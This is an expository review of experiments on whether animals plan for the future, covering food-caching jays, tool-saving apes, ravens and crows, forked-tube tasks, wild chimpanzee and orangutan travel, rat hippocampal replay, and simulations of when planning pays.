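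Each of these explanations covers some of the experiments, and together they cover all of the published results. A supporter of planning can fairly complain that one idea is doing the work of two. Brea and colleagues weakened that complaint by building a single computer model that cannot imagine the future. Their simulated jay has a level of hunger for each food, a memory of what it hid where and how long ago, and a set of preferences for hiding each food in each place. Two rules change the preferences:

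- When the bird searches a place where it hid food, its preference for hiding that food there rises if the food is good and falls if it has rotted or disappeared.
- While the bird is in a place where it could cache and is hungry for a food, its preference for hiding that food there slowly rises.

The second rule produces the breakfast result because a jay that spends three mornings hungry in a room comes to favour hiding food there, without anticipating another hungry morning.

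Brea and colleagues compared the model with 28 published experiments. With simulated groups as small as the real ones, it reproduced the significance of the main statistical tests about half the time. With ten times as many birds, it did so 85% to 90% of the time. A rival model, which replayed past events to estimate a cache's value, did no better. This is good evidence that the existing experiments do not distinguish planning from learning, but it doesn't show that jays don't plan. The simple model also had a lot of freedom, since Brea and colleagues adjusted it separately for each experiment and found no single setting that captured the differences between experiments.

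### When the birds did not plan

The Canada jay ought to be a good candidate for the breakfast test because it depends heavily on its stores. *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) used the procedure that had worked with scrub-jays and found the opposite result, with the birds caching where food was usually available. Brea and colleagues suggest that a sample of six may have been too small. A small sample can easily hide a real preference, but it explains a reversed one less convincingly. The result also counts against Shettleworth's proposal, at least for this species, because birds that spread their supplies evenly should also have avoided the well-stocked location.

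Canada jays feed on cached food through the northern winter. Martin, in *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, found that captive birds choose conifers as hiding places, defend their caches in ways that suit the situation, and adjust the nutrients in what they hide. They failed only when they had to provide for a brief shortage a short time ahead.

Amodio and colleagues tried to separate planning from the even spreading of food, this time with Eurasian jays. Their design was new, although people sometimes describe the study as a failed replication of the breakfast test. Over nine mornings, each bird visited three compartments in rotation while the food on offer alternated from day to day, so each compartment was sometimes well stocked and sometimes not. A bird that followed both cycles could predict which compartment it would be in the next day and which food would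 be missing there. A bird that merely avoided hiding a food where it had often found that food would produce a different pattern.

The six jays in each of the two experiments did neither. In the first, a model in which birds differed in their taste for the two foods but ignored the compartments had a probability of 0.997. In the second, which was simpler because food was either present or absent, a model in which birds spread food evenly across compartments had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for Shettleworth's proposal and 0.002 for planning. Some birds spread their food almost evenly, including one that hid nine, eight and eight items in the three compartments.

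It would be easy to conclude too much from these numbers. Each bird had only one test in each experiment, and in the first experiment one bird hid nothing and another hid a single item. The visits lasted 15 minutes, whereas Raby's scrub-jays spent two hours in each room, and a wild jay would rarely meet a food supply that switched on and off every other day. Amodio and colleagues conclude that their results rule out very large effects of planning or of Shettleworth's mechanism, but not smaller ones.

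Small samples are a problem for the positive results as well. Eight birds produced the main breakfast finding, and hoarding birds often drop out of long experiments. In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, only four of the 11 birds completed the training and took both tests. The evidence from cache protection has also become less secure. Clayton and colleagues argued in 2006 that scrub-jays anticipate theft, because they protect their caches when another bird has watched them hide food. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) looked for similar tactics in Eurasian jays and found little sign that the birds took account of what a rival wanted or could see (*Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*).

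### Can a jay tell an hour from two days?

Even the successful experiments show only that a bird prepared for a later occasion, not that it knew how much later. Thom and Clayton gave eight scrub-jays 40 worms to hide in three trays, then returned one tray after 1 hour, one after 25 hours and one after 49 hours. Most of the birds had mealworms, which spoil quickly, and stored food is always at risk of theft, so the birds had good reason to favour the tray that came back first. After eight trials they still used the first and last trays about equally (p = 0.90). In a second experiment, with one tray at a time, they hid an average of 5.2 worms when the tray came back after 7 minutes and 5.0 when it came back after 26 hours.

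Thom and Clayton think it at least as likely that the jays never learned the delays as that they knew about them and didn't care. They know of no evidence that scrub-jays can tell how long it will be before they recover a cache. They also suggest that a jay may foresee only the next few hours and rely on its inflexible urge to cache for anything beyond that.

Caching in the wild serves outcomes up to nine months away, but the birds' flexible adjustments in these experiments served needs three and a half hours or one night away. If we count only the goals a jay mentally represents, its time horizon is between a few seconds and the next morning, depending on how we interpret the disputed experiments. A stronger test would take the animal outside its natural routine, as in experiments on whether apes and crows will save a tool for later.

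### A general ability or a specialised memory?

Comparisons between species suggest that good caching depends on a narrower skill than general intelligence. *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* compared four members of the crow family. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays, which rely most on stored pine seeds, had more accurate spatial memory than western scrub-jays and Mexican jays. The advantage may not extend to every kind of spatial memory, since Thom and Clayton cite work that found no substantial difference between nutcrackers and scrub-jays in how long they remember places. Scrub-jays are also the birds with the best evidence for planning, so among these species the strongest signs of foresight are not in the birds that wait longest between hiding food and eating it.

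Comparing birds of the same species avoids many of the differences that exist between species. Pravosudov and Clayton (2002), in *A test of the adaptive specialization hypothesis*, studied black-capped chickadees from Alaska and from Colorado, where winters are milder. The Alaskan birds hid more food and were better at finding it. Their hippocampus, the part of the brain most involved in remembering places, was larger and contained more neurons. They also did better on a learning task that required them to remember a location, but the two groups did equally well when the task did not depend on location. This pattern would be expected if harsh winters had favoured a specialised memory for places.

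Recordings from the chickadee hippocampus show how such a memory might keep thousands of caches distinct. For *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird* (2024), Chettih and colleagues recorded neurons while chickadees hid and retrieved seeds. Each time a bird hid a seed, a small set of neurons fired briefly in a pattern unique to that event, which the researchers call a barcode. The pattern returned when the bird retrieved that seed. Two caches close together had unrelated barcodes, even though the neurons that signal the bird's location fired similarly at both. These separate labels would keep one memory from overwriting another. But a barcode identifies a past event, and the recordings provide no evidence that chickadees use barcodes to picture a future meal.

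A memory on this scale does not seem to need elaborate reasoning either. *Remembering the "when"*, from July 2026, tested simple networks that learn by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. In simulations with about 20,000 caching events, three types of food and 1,000 possible hiding places, the networks performed well at recalling which food was where and how long it had been there.

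Roth, LaDage and Pravosudov (2010), in *Learning capabilities enhanced in harsh environments*, raised chickadees from the northern and southern extremes of the species' range under the same conditions from the age of ten days. The northern birds were better at solving an unfamiliar problem, so the difference was probably inherited. Harsh winters may therefore have favoured wider problem-solving ability as well as a better memory for places, which complicates the case for a purely specialised skill. Levin's claim predicts such a link between long-term food storing and intelligence, but the demands of winter could have produced both without either causing the other.

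## Can apes, crows and elephants prepare for events outside their natural routines?

The psychologist Endel Tulving based a test of foresight on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding because she has not brought a spoon. The next evening she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. In a "spoon test", an animal meets a problem that it cannot solve without a particular object. Later, with the problem out of sight, it gets a chance to take that object and keep it until the problem returns.

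The story works because children have no instinct to take cutlery to bed. Jays store food naturally, so a jay that hides food for tomorrow may be relying on an adaptation that serves only food storing. Researchers therefore prefer to test animals with tools, or with tokens they can trade for food, and to choose species that do not use these in the wild. These species are then unlikely to have evolved the right response already.

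### Tools saved overnight

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology gave a spoon test to great apes in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They began with five bonobos and five orangutans, according to *Apes Able to Think Ahead* (2006), a news report. Each ape learned to insert a tube into an apparatus to get a reward. The researchers then blocked the apparatus and laid out one suitable tube and three useless objects. After a few minutes they led the ape to a waiting room and cleared away everything it had left behind. When the ape returned an hour later, it could get the reward only if it had taken the tube with it and brought it back.

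The apes saved suitable tools more often than the baseline rate, even after a 14-hour wait. In a third experiment, the tool was a hook for reaching a bottle, and apes succeeded without seeing the apparatus when they chose. Mulcahy and Call then tried to rule out that the apes had simply learned that carrying a tool earned a reward. They rewarded four new apes for bringing the tool back, without requiring them to use it. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of them never brought the tool and the other two seldom did.

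In 2008, Mathias and Helena Osvath tested whether apes would pass up food for a tool they could use later. Two chimpanzees and an orangutan had learned to drink fruit soup through a hose. They could then take either a grape to eat at once or the hose, which would be useful about 70 minutes later. They usually took the hose. In a later experiment, they picked out unfamiliar objects that would do the same job, which suggests that they were not just attached to a familiar tool. The study tested only three animals, so it is weak evidence about apes in general.

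In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath used the method to test five hand-raised ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. In one task, a raven had to put a stone of the right size into an apparatus, and in the other, it had to give a person a token in exchange for food. Four birds did each task. They chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones, and 15 minutes later the apparatus or the person appeared in a different place.

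The ravens chose the token on 143 of 144 occasions and later exchanged about 78% of the tokens they had taken. They chose and used the stone in about 79% of trials. One female lowered that figure after she discovered on her ninth trial how to open the apparatus without a stone. On the first trial of each task, every bird chose the useful object, and in six of the eight cases the bird then used it. When Kabadayi and Osvath lengthened the wait to 17 hours, three birds succeeded with the stone in 89% of trials and four succeeded with the token in 96%.

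Two further experiments added a piece of food to the tray. The ravens always took the food when the tray held nothing useful. They chose the stone or token in nearly three-quarters of trials when they could use it 15 minutes later, and in every trial when they could use it immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath infer that the birds took account of how long they would have to wait for the better reward.

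The ravens kept their stones and tokens by hiding them, as they do with food, so they were putting an old habit to a new use. That is still more flexible than storing food for winter. Kabadayi and Osvath add that monkeys do not solve such tasks and that the ravens bartered more successfully than apes had. Since apes and members of the crow family also do well on many other problems, the results seem to fit the idea that time horizons lengthen with intelligence, although the species had not had the same training before the tests.

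The best-known case outside an experiment is a male chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo who gathered stones while he was calm and threw them at visitors hours later. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, a 2012 study, proposes a way an animal could prepare for a mood it is not yet in. When the animal imagines a situation, the older parts of its brain that govern motivation may react almost as if the situation were real. Observations of one chimpanzee cannot confirm this, especially since nobody controlled his earlier experience with stones and visitors.

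### How a stone becomes worth having

An animal might save a tool because it expects to need it, or because it has come to value the tool itself. Animal trainers rely on the second process, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. A rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn new behaviour merely to hear the click. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) used this process to build a simulated animal that cannot imagine the future, and tested it in simulations of the ape and raven experiments.

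The simulated animal stores two kinds of learned value. The value v belongs to an action towards an object, such as picking up a stone. The value w belongs to an object or situation in itself. After each step, the animal moves both values towards the worth of whatever came next:

change in v = 0.2 × (u + w_next − v)

change in w = 0.2 × (u + w_next − w)

Here u is the inborn value of what came next, and w_next is its learned value. Lind set u at 6 for the preferred food. The animal chooses each action with a probability proportional to eᵛ, so it usually chooses the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another.

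Suppose a raven picks up a stone, puts it in the apparatus and gets food. The stone and apparatus have no inborn value, and for simplicity they also start with no learned value. In the first round the apparatus gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, because food followed it. The stone gains nothing, because the apparatus still had no value when the bird reached it. In the second round the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After ten rounds the apparatus has a value of about 5.4 and the stone about 3.7. Value has passed from the food to the apparatus and from the apparatus to the stone, so the bird will now take the stone even when the apparatus is out of sight.

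This also produces what looks like self-control. Lind gave the small piece of food on the tray a value of 2, and in this example the stone is worth more than that by the sixth round. A bird that then turns down the food is choosing the more valuable of the two items in front of it. The length of the wait hardly matters, because both kinds of value are long-term memories. If Lind is right, a success after 17 hours is no better evidence of foresight than a success after 15 minutes.

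Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. They chose the useful objects well above chance and reproduced several finer patterns. Simulated ravens did better than simulated apes, as in the real studies, because the ravens had more training. They had exchanged a token 35 times before the first test and, unlike the apes, had learned in a separate session that the other objects were useless. This training may also explain why the ravens succeeded on their first trials, since the stone and token had gained their value before testing began. The ravens also chose perfectly when there was no wait, which happens in the model because each choice led to food at once. A simpler model without w never learned to take the tool and increasingly took the small piece of food.

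Lind's simulations did not match the animals' behavior exactly. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, and the simulated apes carried the tool more often in Mulcahy and Call's control experiment than real apes did. Lind considers that control hard to interpret because the link between the tool and the reward was unclear. He also had to assume some quantities, such as how much the ravens preferred one food to the other. He concludes only that associative learning could account for both studies, and a simulation cannot show that the animals actually relied on it.

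Hampton (2019) argues in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the raven study does not demonstrate planning, and that researchers should design experiments that explicitly test the alternatives. He and other critics point out that in the standard spoon test, the useful object is usually the only one on the tray with a history of reward, so an animal can choose correctly by taking whatever it values most at that moment.

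Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "planning". In a reply to critics, quoted by Lind, Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of the senses, in domains for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet that definition without representing a goal, because they store only the stone's value and not its use. An animal that knew what the stone was for should lose interest in it if the apparatus disappeared or the food lost its appeal. Lind recommends testing for this without rewards, so that the animal cannot learn the correct response during the test.

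### Choosing among tools that have all worked

The value of an object can mislead children too. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects. They had reason to value both, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at chance, although they remembered the problem. A younger child could therefore pass an ordinary spoon test without foresight.

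Boeckle's team gave crows a test with the same difficulty. The team, which included Nicola Clayton and Thomas Suddendorf, had some members who had defended generous interpretations of animal planning and others who had defended sceptical ones. It registered its method before the results were in. The crows learned to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform and a hook to operate a food dispenser. All three tools had therefore earned them food, but each worked with only one device.

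The crows then learned the experiment's timetable with the tube alone. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute, then moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could take one item from a box that held the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a bit of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the tube. In some trials the researchers put the apple in the tube and meat in the box, so the best choice was to ignore the tools and eat the meat. Only four of the nine crows that began training got through this stage.

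In the test, the researchers replaced the tube with the platform in five trials and with the dispenser in the other five. The stick, which had most recently earned food, was now always wrong. One crow chose the right tool in nine of the ten trials, two did so in seven, and the fourth in three. Choosing at random among the five items would give two correct answers on average. The three successful crows would still have beaten chance if the birds had learned to ignore the ball and the apple, which would raise the chance level to one in three.

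A fixed preference for one tool cannot explain these scores, because a bird that always took the stone would have been right only five times. But the two scores of seven are less secure than the score of nine. If a crow noticed only that the tube was missing, rejected the stick for that reason and guessed between the stone and the hook, it would get seven or more right about 17% of the time.

Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely but cannot completely rule it out. Seeing the platform might bring the stone to mind, and that effect might last five minutes even if the crow doesn't expect to see the platform again. To test this, they suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the bird before it chooses. A crow that normally picks the stone because it expects to need it should then take the apple instead.

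New Caledonian crows are also an unusual choice for a spoon test, since they use stick tools in the wild. Nobody has seen wild ones use stones, and they do not drop hooks into machines, so the actions in the test were new. But they may enjoy using tools. Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) report in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* that these crows respond more optimistically to an ambiguous signal after using a tool. Enjoyment of tool use could help explain why they ignored the apple, but not why they picked the stone on one trial and the hook on the next.

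### Preparing for two possible outcomes

In all these experiments the future event was fixed, but people also prepare for events that may not happen, as when they carry an umbrella in case it rains. Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf devised a test of this ability in 2016. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of two openings. To be sure of catching it, a subject has to put a hand under each. According to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025), four-year-old children covered both openings immediately and kept doing so, while two-year-olds and great apes tried to guess the right opening and covered only that one.

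The apes were physically able to cover both openings. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (Redshaw and Suddendorf, 2024) reports that five of the 14 apes and monkeys in the pair's experiments covered both at some point without training, but all five went back to covering one. Lambert and Osvath questioned the task itself in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018). Their chimpanzees covered both openings in only 24% of trials even when two tubes each dropped a reward at the same time, so the action seems awkward for them. But the rate fell to 3% when a single reward might come from either tube, and Redshaw and Suddendorf reasonably conclude that awkwardness cannot be the whole explanation.

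Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, designed a task to suit chimpanzees better. Fifteen chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda were each given two tilting platforms with a piece of food on each. A human competitor dropped a stone down a tube to tip one platform and steal its food, which the chimpanzee could prevent by holding that platform steady. The chimpanzee could see which platform the stone would hit when the tube was straight, but when it was forked, the stone could hit either. The chimpanzees held both platforms in 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one, and they showed no sign of learning over the trials.

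The difference is real, but it has a simpler explanation. Redshaw and Suddendorf point out that a chimpanzee could want the left piece of food *and* the right piece without understanding that the stone would hit the left *or* the right. Two tube exits, one above each piece, might have drawn more attention to both. Oddly, the animals also held both platforms in half of the trials in which only one was at risk. In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* (2024), Engelmann's team agree that no single test can settle whether an animal that cannot speak represents alternative possibilities.

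Better evidence came in 2026 from *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually-exclusive possibilities and collective context strengthens this behavior*. Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues expected individual chimpanzees to fail and wanted to know whether pairs would succeed by covering one opening each. They used a tube shaped like an upside-down U and a single piece of food, which avoids the problem of an animal covering both openings simply because it wants two rewards. Pairs covered one opening each in only 12 of 684 trials, but 11 of the 21 chimpanzees had already covered both openings at least once when tested alone. Four had done so in at least half of their trials, and one in all 18.

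After working in pairs, eight chimpanzees covered both openings in at least half of the trials they did alone. Warren and colleagues found that the animals did not improve steadily over more trials, and suspect that competition had made them more motivated. The chimpanzees lived at the same sanctuary as Engelmann's, so some may already have practised a two-handed response to a forked tube. They might also have covered both openings out of a habit of matching each hand to a hole, which Redshaw and Suddendorf accept as a possible explanation even for children. Still, the claim that apes can prepare for only one outcome at a time seems weaker than in 2016.

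Elephants have large brains and solve unfamiliar problems. Because an elephant has only one trunk, it can cover both openings of a forked tube only by putting the tip under one and curling the rest under the other. Hope and colleagues tested 12 Asian elephants in Thailand, alone and in pairs, mostly for about 180 trials in each condition. Eight covered both openings at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, came to do it fairly consistently. She first covered both after 205 trials. From then on, she did so in 46% of her trials alone and got the food in 61.5%, compared with the 50% expected from covering one opening.

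Nammei's late discovery looks more like trial-and-error learning than a sudden grasp of the two possibilities. The other elephants switched sides less and less as testing went on. Staying at one opening gets half of the food with very little effort, so it doesn't necessarily mean they misunderstood the tube. When elephants were tested in pairs, one or the other got the food in 60% of trials, although they often competed for it. Handlers say some elephants stuff mud into the bells around their necks, perhaps to avoid being heard later that night, but this evidence is only anecdotal.

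The forked-tube task requires an animal to look a few seconds ahead. It tests how many possible futures the animal can prepare for, so a species could do well on it while having a very short time horizon.

### Cuttlefish that leave room for shrimp

Cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, also adjust their behaviour to a later meal. In 2020 Pauline Billard, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues studied European cuttlefish, which prefer shrimp to crab. The cuttlefish ate fewer crabs during the day when shrimp arrived every evening than when shrimp arrived on random evenings. They changed their habits again when the researchers changed the pattern.

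The cuttlefish's behaviour serves an outcome several hours away and responds to new conditions, so it is more than a fixed instinct. The experiment is not a spoon test, because eating is part of a cuttlefish's normal routine and the animal had many days to learn the pattern. It could learn that days when it eats few crabs end well, without imagining the evening. But the same kind of explanation could account for many of the results from apes and ravens, and it would be inconsistent to apply it only to cuttlefish, whose brains are less familiar to us.

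### Seventeen hours

The longest wait in these controlled experiments was the ravens' 17 hours, compared with 14 for the apes. Jays that store food for breakfast also prepare one night ahead, if they are planning at all. Even for ravens, the 17-hour figure is an uncertain measure of ability. Lind notes that the overnight test was actually the third experiment run. The birds tested with the stone had already had 28 trials in which the same stone could earn food. The ravens' success on first trials, which Kabadayi and Osvath regard as crucial evidence of planning, came after waits of 15 minutes.

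In the crow study, the birds had to choose among several tools that had all earned food, then wait ten minutes before using the one they chose. No controlled experiment has shown an ape or a crow preparing for an event even two weeks away, the shorter of the limits that Levin suggested for a dog. The longest horizon that experimenters have demonstrated in a non-human animal is 17 hours, but this may not be the limit, because they have seldom tried waits of more than a day.

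## How far ahead in space do animals plan their routes?

The apes and ravens that saved tools overnight did not have to travel far to use them. But a cognitive light cone covers space as well as time, and Levin's guess about the dog concerned both the next town and the next month. Laboratories are too small to test planning over long distances, so most of the evidence comes from people who follow wild animals and record where they go. A long journey does not by itself show planning, since a migrating bird can cross an ocean on an inherited heading. Observers therefore look for animals whose destinations change from day to day and who adjust their behaviour to the day's destination before setting out.

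### Leaving early for figs

In the Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire, Janmaat, Polansky and colleagues (2014) followed five adult female chimpanzees for 275 days, during three periods when fruit was scarce. Their paper, *Wild chimpanzees plan their breakfast time, type, and location*, relates where each female slept and when she left her nest to what she ate for breakfast. Figs stay ripe only briefly and attract monkeys, squirrels and birds, so a chimpanzee that arrives late may find the tree stripped. Chimpanzees don't need to hurry to other foods, such as *Panda* nuts, which only they can open because it takes a tool.

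The female chimpanzees left earlier when they were going to eat figs for breakfast, but only if the fig tree was far away. *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) explains that they reached distant fig trees at about the same time as near ones, so the early start made up for the longer walk. When they ate other foods, they sometimes left as much as two hours later. All of them had young offspring, and leopards hunt on the forest floor, so walking in the dark was risky. Even so, they set out before sunrise on a fifth of the mornings when they ate figs, according to the Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig*.

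The chimpanzees also seem to have chosen where to nest based on what they would eat the next morning. The science journalist Ed Yong (2014), in *The Early Chimp Gets The Fig*, reports that before a fig breakfast, the nest lay close to a straight line between the last feeding place and the fig tree. Before other breakfasts, it was often off to one side. If the chimpanzees had just kept walking in the same direction, the type of fruit should have made no difference.

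Several simpler explanations fit the evidence badly. The chimpanzees usually could not see the trees they were heading for. They left earliest when figs were far away, whereas smell should have drawn them out earliest when figs were close. Janmaat never saw them use the same pair of sleeping and breakfast trees twice, so they were not repeating a fixed route. Temperature, rainfall and the presence of males did not account for the pattern either. Late risers did not stop at stripped fig trees before going elsewhere, as they should have if females that happened to wake early had taken the figs and left the rest to settle for other food.

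Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, raise two objections to the 2014 analysis. First, it excluded repeat visits to a breakfast tree, which rules out learning during the study, but the chimpanzees were adults who could have learned the tree's timing in earlier years. Second, a chimpanzee walking to breakfast is probably already hungry, so she may not be anticipating a future need. This objection seems weaker for where she builds her nest, since she builds it after a day of feeding. Thom and Clayton suggest delaying a chimpanzee on her way to breakfast and checking whether she switches to a tree that is less likely to be empty when she arrives.

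Other work in the same forest supports the idea that chimpanzees act on expectations about food they cannot sense. Of the trees that the females inspected, 38% had no fruit, so the colour or smell of fruit could not have attracted them. They were more likely to check an empty tree if trees of its species tend to fruit at the same time, even after Janmaat allowed for how common fruiting trees of that species were. One female, followed in three successive years, was more likely to check trees where she had found large crops in earlier years. She therefore remembered crops for at least a year, a longer span than the one night ahead that chimpanzees planned in the breakfast study.

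### Calls that point towards tomorrow

Mature male Sumatran orangutans with cheek flanges give "long calls" that carry more than a kilometre, and they face one way throughout each call. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, analysed 1,169 of these calls by 15 males. They measured the angle between the direction a male called and the direction from that spot to each of his later positions. If calling and travel were unrelated, the angle would average 90°. After the day's first spontaneous call (one that no rival or falling tree had provoked), the median angle was 45° an hour later and 59° after five hours. It stayed reliably below 90° for eight hours.

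The more striking result comes from 41 spontaneous calls that males gave just before settling down for the night. The males' hourly median deviation from the call's direction stayed between about 50° and 70° until four o'clock the next afternoon. That is around 22 hours after the call, compared with 17 for the ravens. The prediction is loose, since a median of 60° means a male was more than 60° off course half the time. It also covers a modest distance, because these males travel only about a kilometre a day.

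Two features of the data weaken the evidence for the 22 hours. One dominant male gave 30 of the 41 calls. Also, every angle is measured from the place of the call, so a single long move in the right direction at dawn would keep the angles small all day, even if the male then wandered. The best evidence against this explanation comes from 18 evenings when the call pointed more than 45° away from the male's recent travel. At seven the next morning the median angle was 85°, close to chance, but from noon to three o'clock it was between about 38° and 54°. The males seem to have gone elsewhere first, perhaps to feed, and turned in the direction of the call later. Neither momentum nor an early move in the right direction explains the smaller angles after noon.

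The males did not go back to the calling place first, so nothing there could have reminded them of the direction. They may have used the sun or some other compass to hold their course, but they still had to remember the course itself, which changed from day to day. Other orangutans also responded to the calls. The next morning, 13 females set off at a median of only 30° from the direction in which they had heard the call, while seven other males moved further away from the caller.

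Van Schaik and colleagues conclude that the males plan using episodic memory, and van Schaik told Yong that great apes probably engage in mental time travel routinely. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a male can keep a direction or destination in mind overnight and return to it after a detour, which he could do without imagining his arrival.

Animals can also make evening decisions that suit the next day by responding to clues available that evening. In *Thermal adaptation and the potential anticipation of overnight weather*, Al-Razi, Muhayeyezu and colleagues (2026) studied chimpanzee nests in a cool mountain forest in Rwanda. In nine of 14 comparisons, the coming night's weather explained the nests better than the weather at the time of building. Most of the differences were small, though, and temperatures at the two times were strongly correlated (r = 0.71). The chimpanzees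 might have been responding to signs of the night's weather already present at dusk, and Al-Razi and colleagues do not regard the result as conclusive evidence of anticipation.

### Tools carried to termite nests

Wild chimpanzees also bring tools to places where they will need them. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, examined a year of footage from cameras at termite nests in the Republic of Congo. The chimpanzees use a stout stick to puncture an underground nest and a flexible stem to fish out the termites. They brought 188 of 237 fishing stems with them, but only 8 of 42 puncturing sticks. The stems are fragile, while the sticks last for weeks or months and are often still at the nest from an earlier visit. The chimpanzees never brought the twigs they use to open holes in above-ground nests.

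This selectivity suggests that the chimpanzees know what they will find at the nest, but learning a separate habit for each tool would make them equally selective. Musgrave and colleagues expected the animals to be planning for a current need, because a chimpanzee on its way to a termite nest already wants termites. The journeys may also be short. Suitable stems grew about six metres from the nests on average, and a camera at the nest cannot show how far an animal has carried its tool. At Mahale in Tanzania, chimpanzees usually carried ant-fishing tools only short distances, though one journey was about 70 metres.

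Nut cracking is better evidence that chimpanzees take distance into account. Here too they may already want nuts when they choose a hammer, but at Taï they prefer heavy hammers when the anvil is near and lighter ones as the distance grows, even when the anvil is out of sight.

### Paths in a rat's hippocampus

In field studies, researchers have to infer an animal's planned route from its behaviour, but brain recordings can sometimes show a path before the animal takes it. Neurons in the hippocampus called place cells each fire mainly when a rat is in one particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can work out which location their activity represents, even when the rat is somewhere else.

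In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded up to 250 place cells at a time in each of four rats. The rats searched a two-metre-square arena with 36 small wells for chocolate milk, which appeared alternately in a "home" well and an unpredictable well. A different well served as home each day, and for the first 19 trials the rat had to return to it from a new starting point each time.

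When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in rapid sequence, tracing a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than at any other well. The sequences also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even on the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than the home well, the sequences tended to point toward that destination instead. The direction the rat was facing did not explain why the sequences matched its upcoming path.

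These paths were between 40 centimetres and two metres long, partly because Pfeiffer and Foster discarded shorter ones and the arena allowed little more. They compared each sequence with roughly the next ten seconds of movement. The experiment is good evidence that rats' brains can represent a route before the rats take it, but these routes covered far less distance and time than an orangutan's next day of travel. The arena also had no barriers that the rats had to find a way around.

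A sequence that predicts a route might help the rat choose it, or it might reflect a choice made elsewhere in the brain. In *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, Pfeiffer (2018) allows that some sequences may be incidental products of existing connections between neurons. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes four rats that learned to avoid a maze arm where they received shocks. Most of their sequences occurred at the main reward site between trials, and they showed no bias towards either the safe arm or the shock arm. In one rat, two sequences just before a choice ran up the shock arm, but the rat then took the safe arm. It may have considered the shock arm and rejected it, but two events are too few to tell.

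Experiments that interfere with the hippocampus have had mixed results. Pfeiffer and Foster cite one in which disrupting the brain events that accompany these sequences in awake rats impaired working memory but not long-established memory. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. The sequences may matter most when the goal keeps moving, as it did in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena.

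People seem to use such sequences for more than one purpose. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people's brains replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, their brains replayed paths they had visited less recently, which may help to preserve old memories. Thom and Clayton add that the human hippocampus is active when people imagine a scene that isn't set at any particular time. Planning may draw on the ability to assemble a path or a scene, but people may also use that ability without planning.

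### When does looking ahead help?

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) proposes that planning depends on what an animal can see. An animal can see about a hundred times farther in air than in water. A fish may have only a second to react to a predator, while a land animal that spots one in the distance has time to compare escape routes. Comparing them is worthwhile only if the landscape offers several good routes and the best one depends on what the predator does.

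Mugan and MacIver simulated a prey animal crossing a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator started in a random place, moved one and a half times as fast as the prey on average, and chased it three-quarters of the time. Some prey followed habits, choosing a complete route that had worked before and keeping to it whatever the predator did. Others planned again at every step by simulating their own possible moves and the predator's responses. The researchers let these planners simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 possible states, and measured the gain from planning as the average rise in survival from one level to the next.

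On an open grid, which stood in for open water, this gain grew as the prey could see further. But habit did about as well as the deepest planning at every visual range, because nearly all successful routes stayed close to the edges. Mugan and MacIver then gave the prey an unlimited view and added obstacles, with 20 random landscapes at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning clearly beat habit (p < 10⁻⁴) only when roughly 8% to 15% of squares were blocked, a middling level at which the prey could hide behind obstacles or lead the predator the wrong way round them. With fewer or more obstacles, habit was again about as good. When they shortened the prey's view in landscapes with many possible routes, planners did no better than habit-following prey with a full view.

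Mugan and MacIver compared the grids with measurements of real habitats and found that the landscapes favourable to planning resembled savanna, with its mixture of open ground and cover. Planning had a clear advantage in grids that resembled land (p < 10⁻⁹), but not in those that resembled coral reefs (p = 0.3) or sparse coastal waters (p = 0.07).

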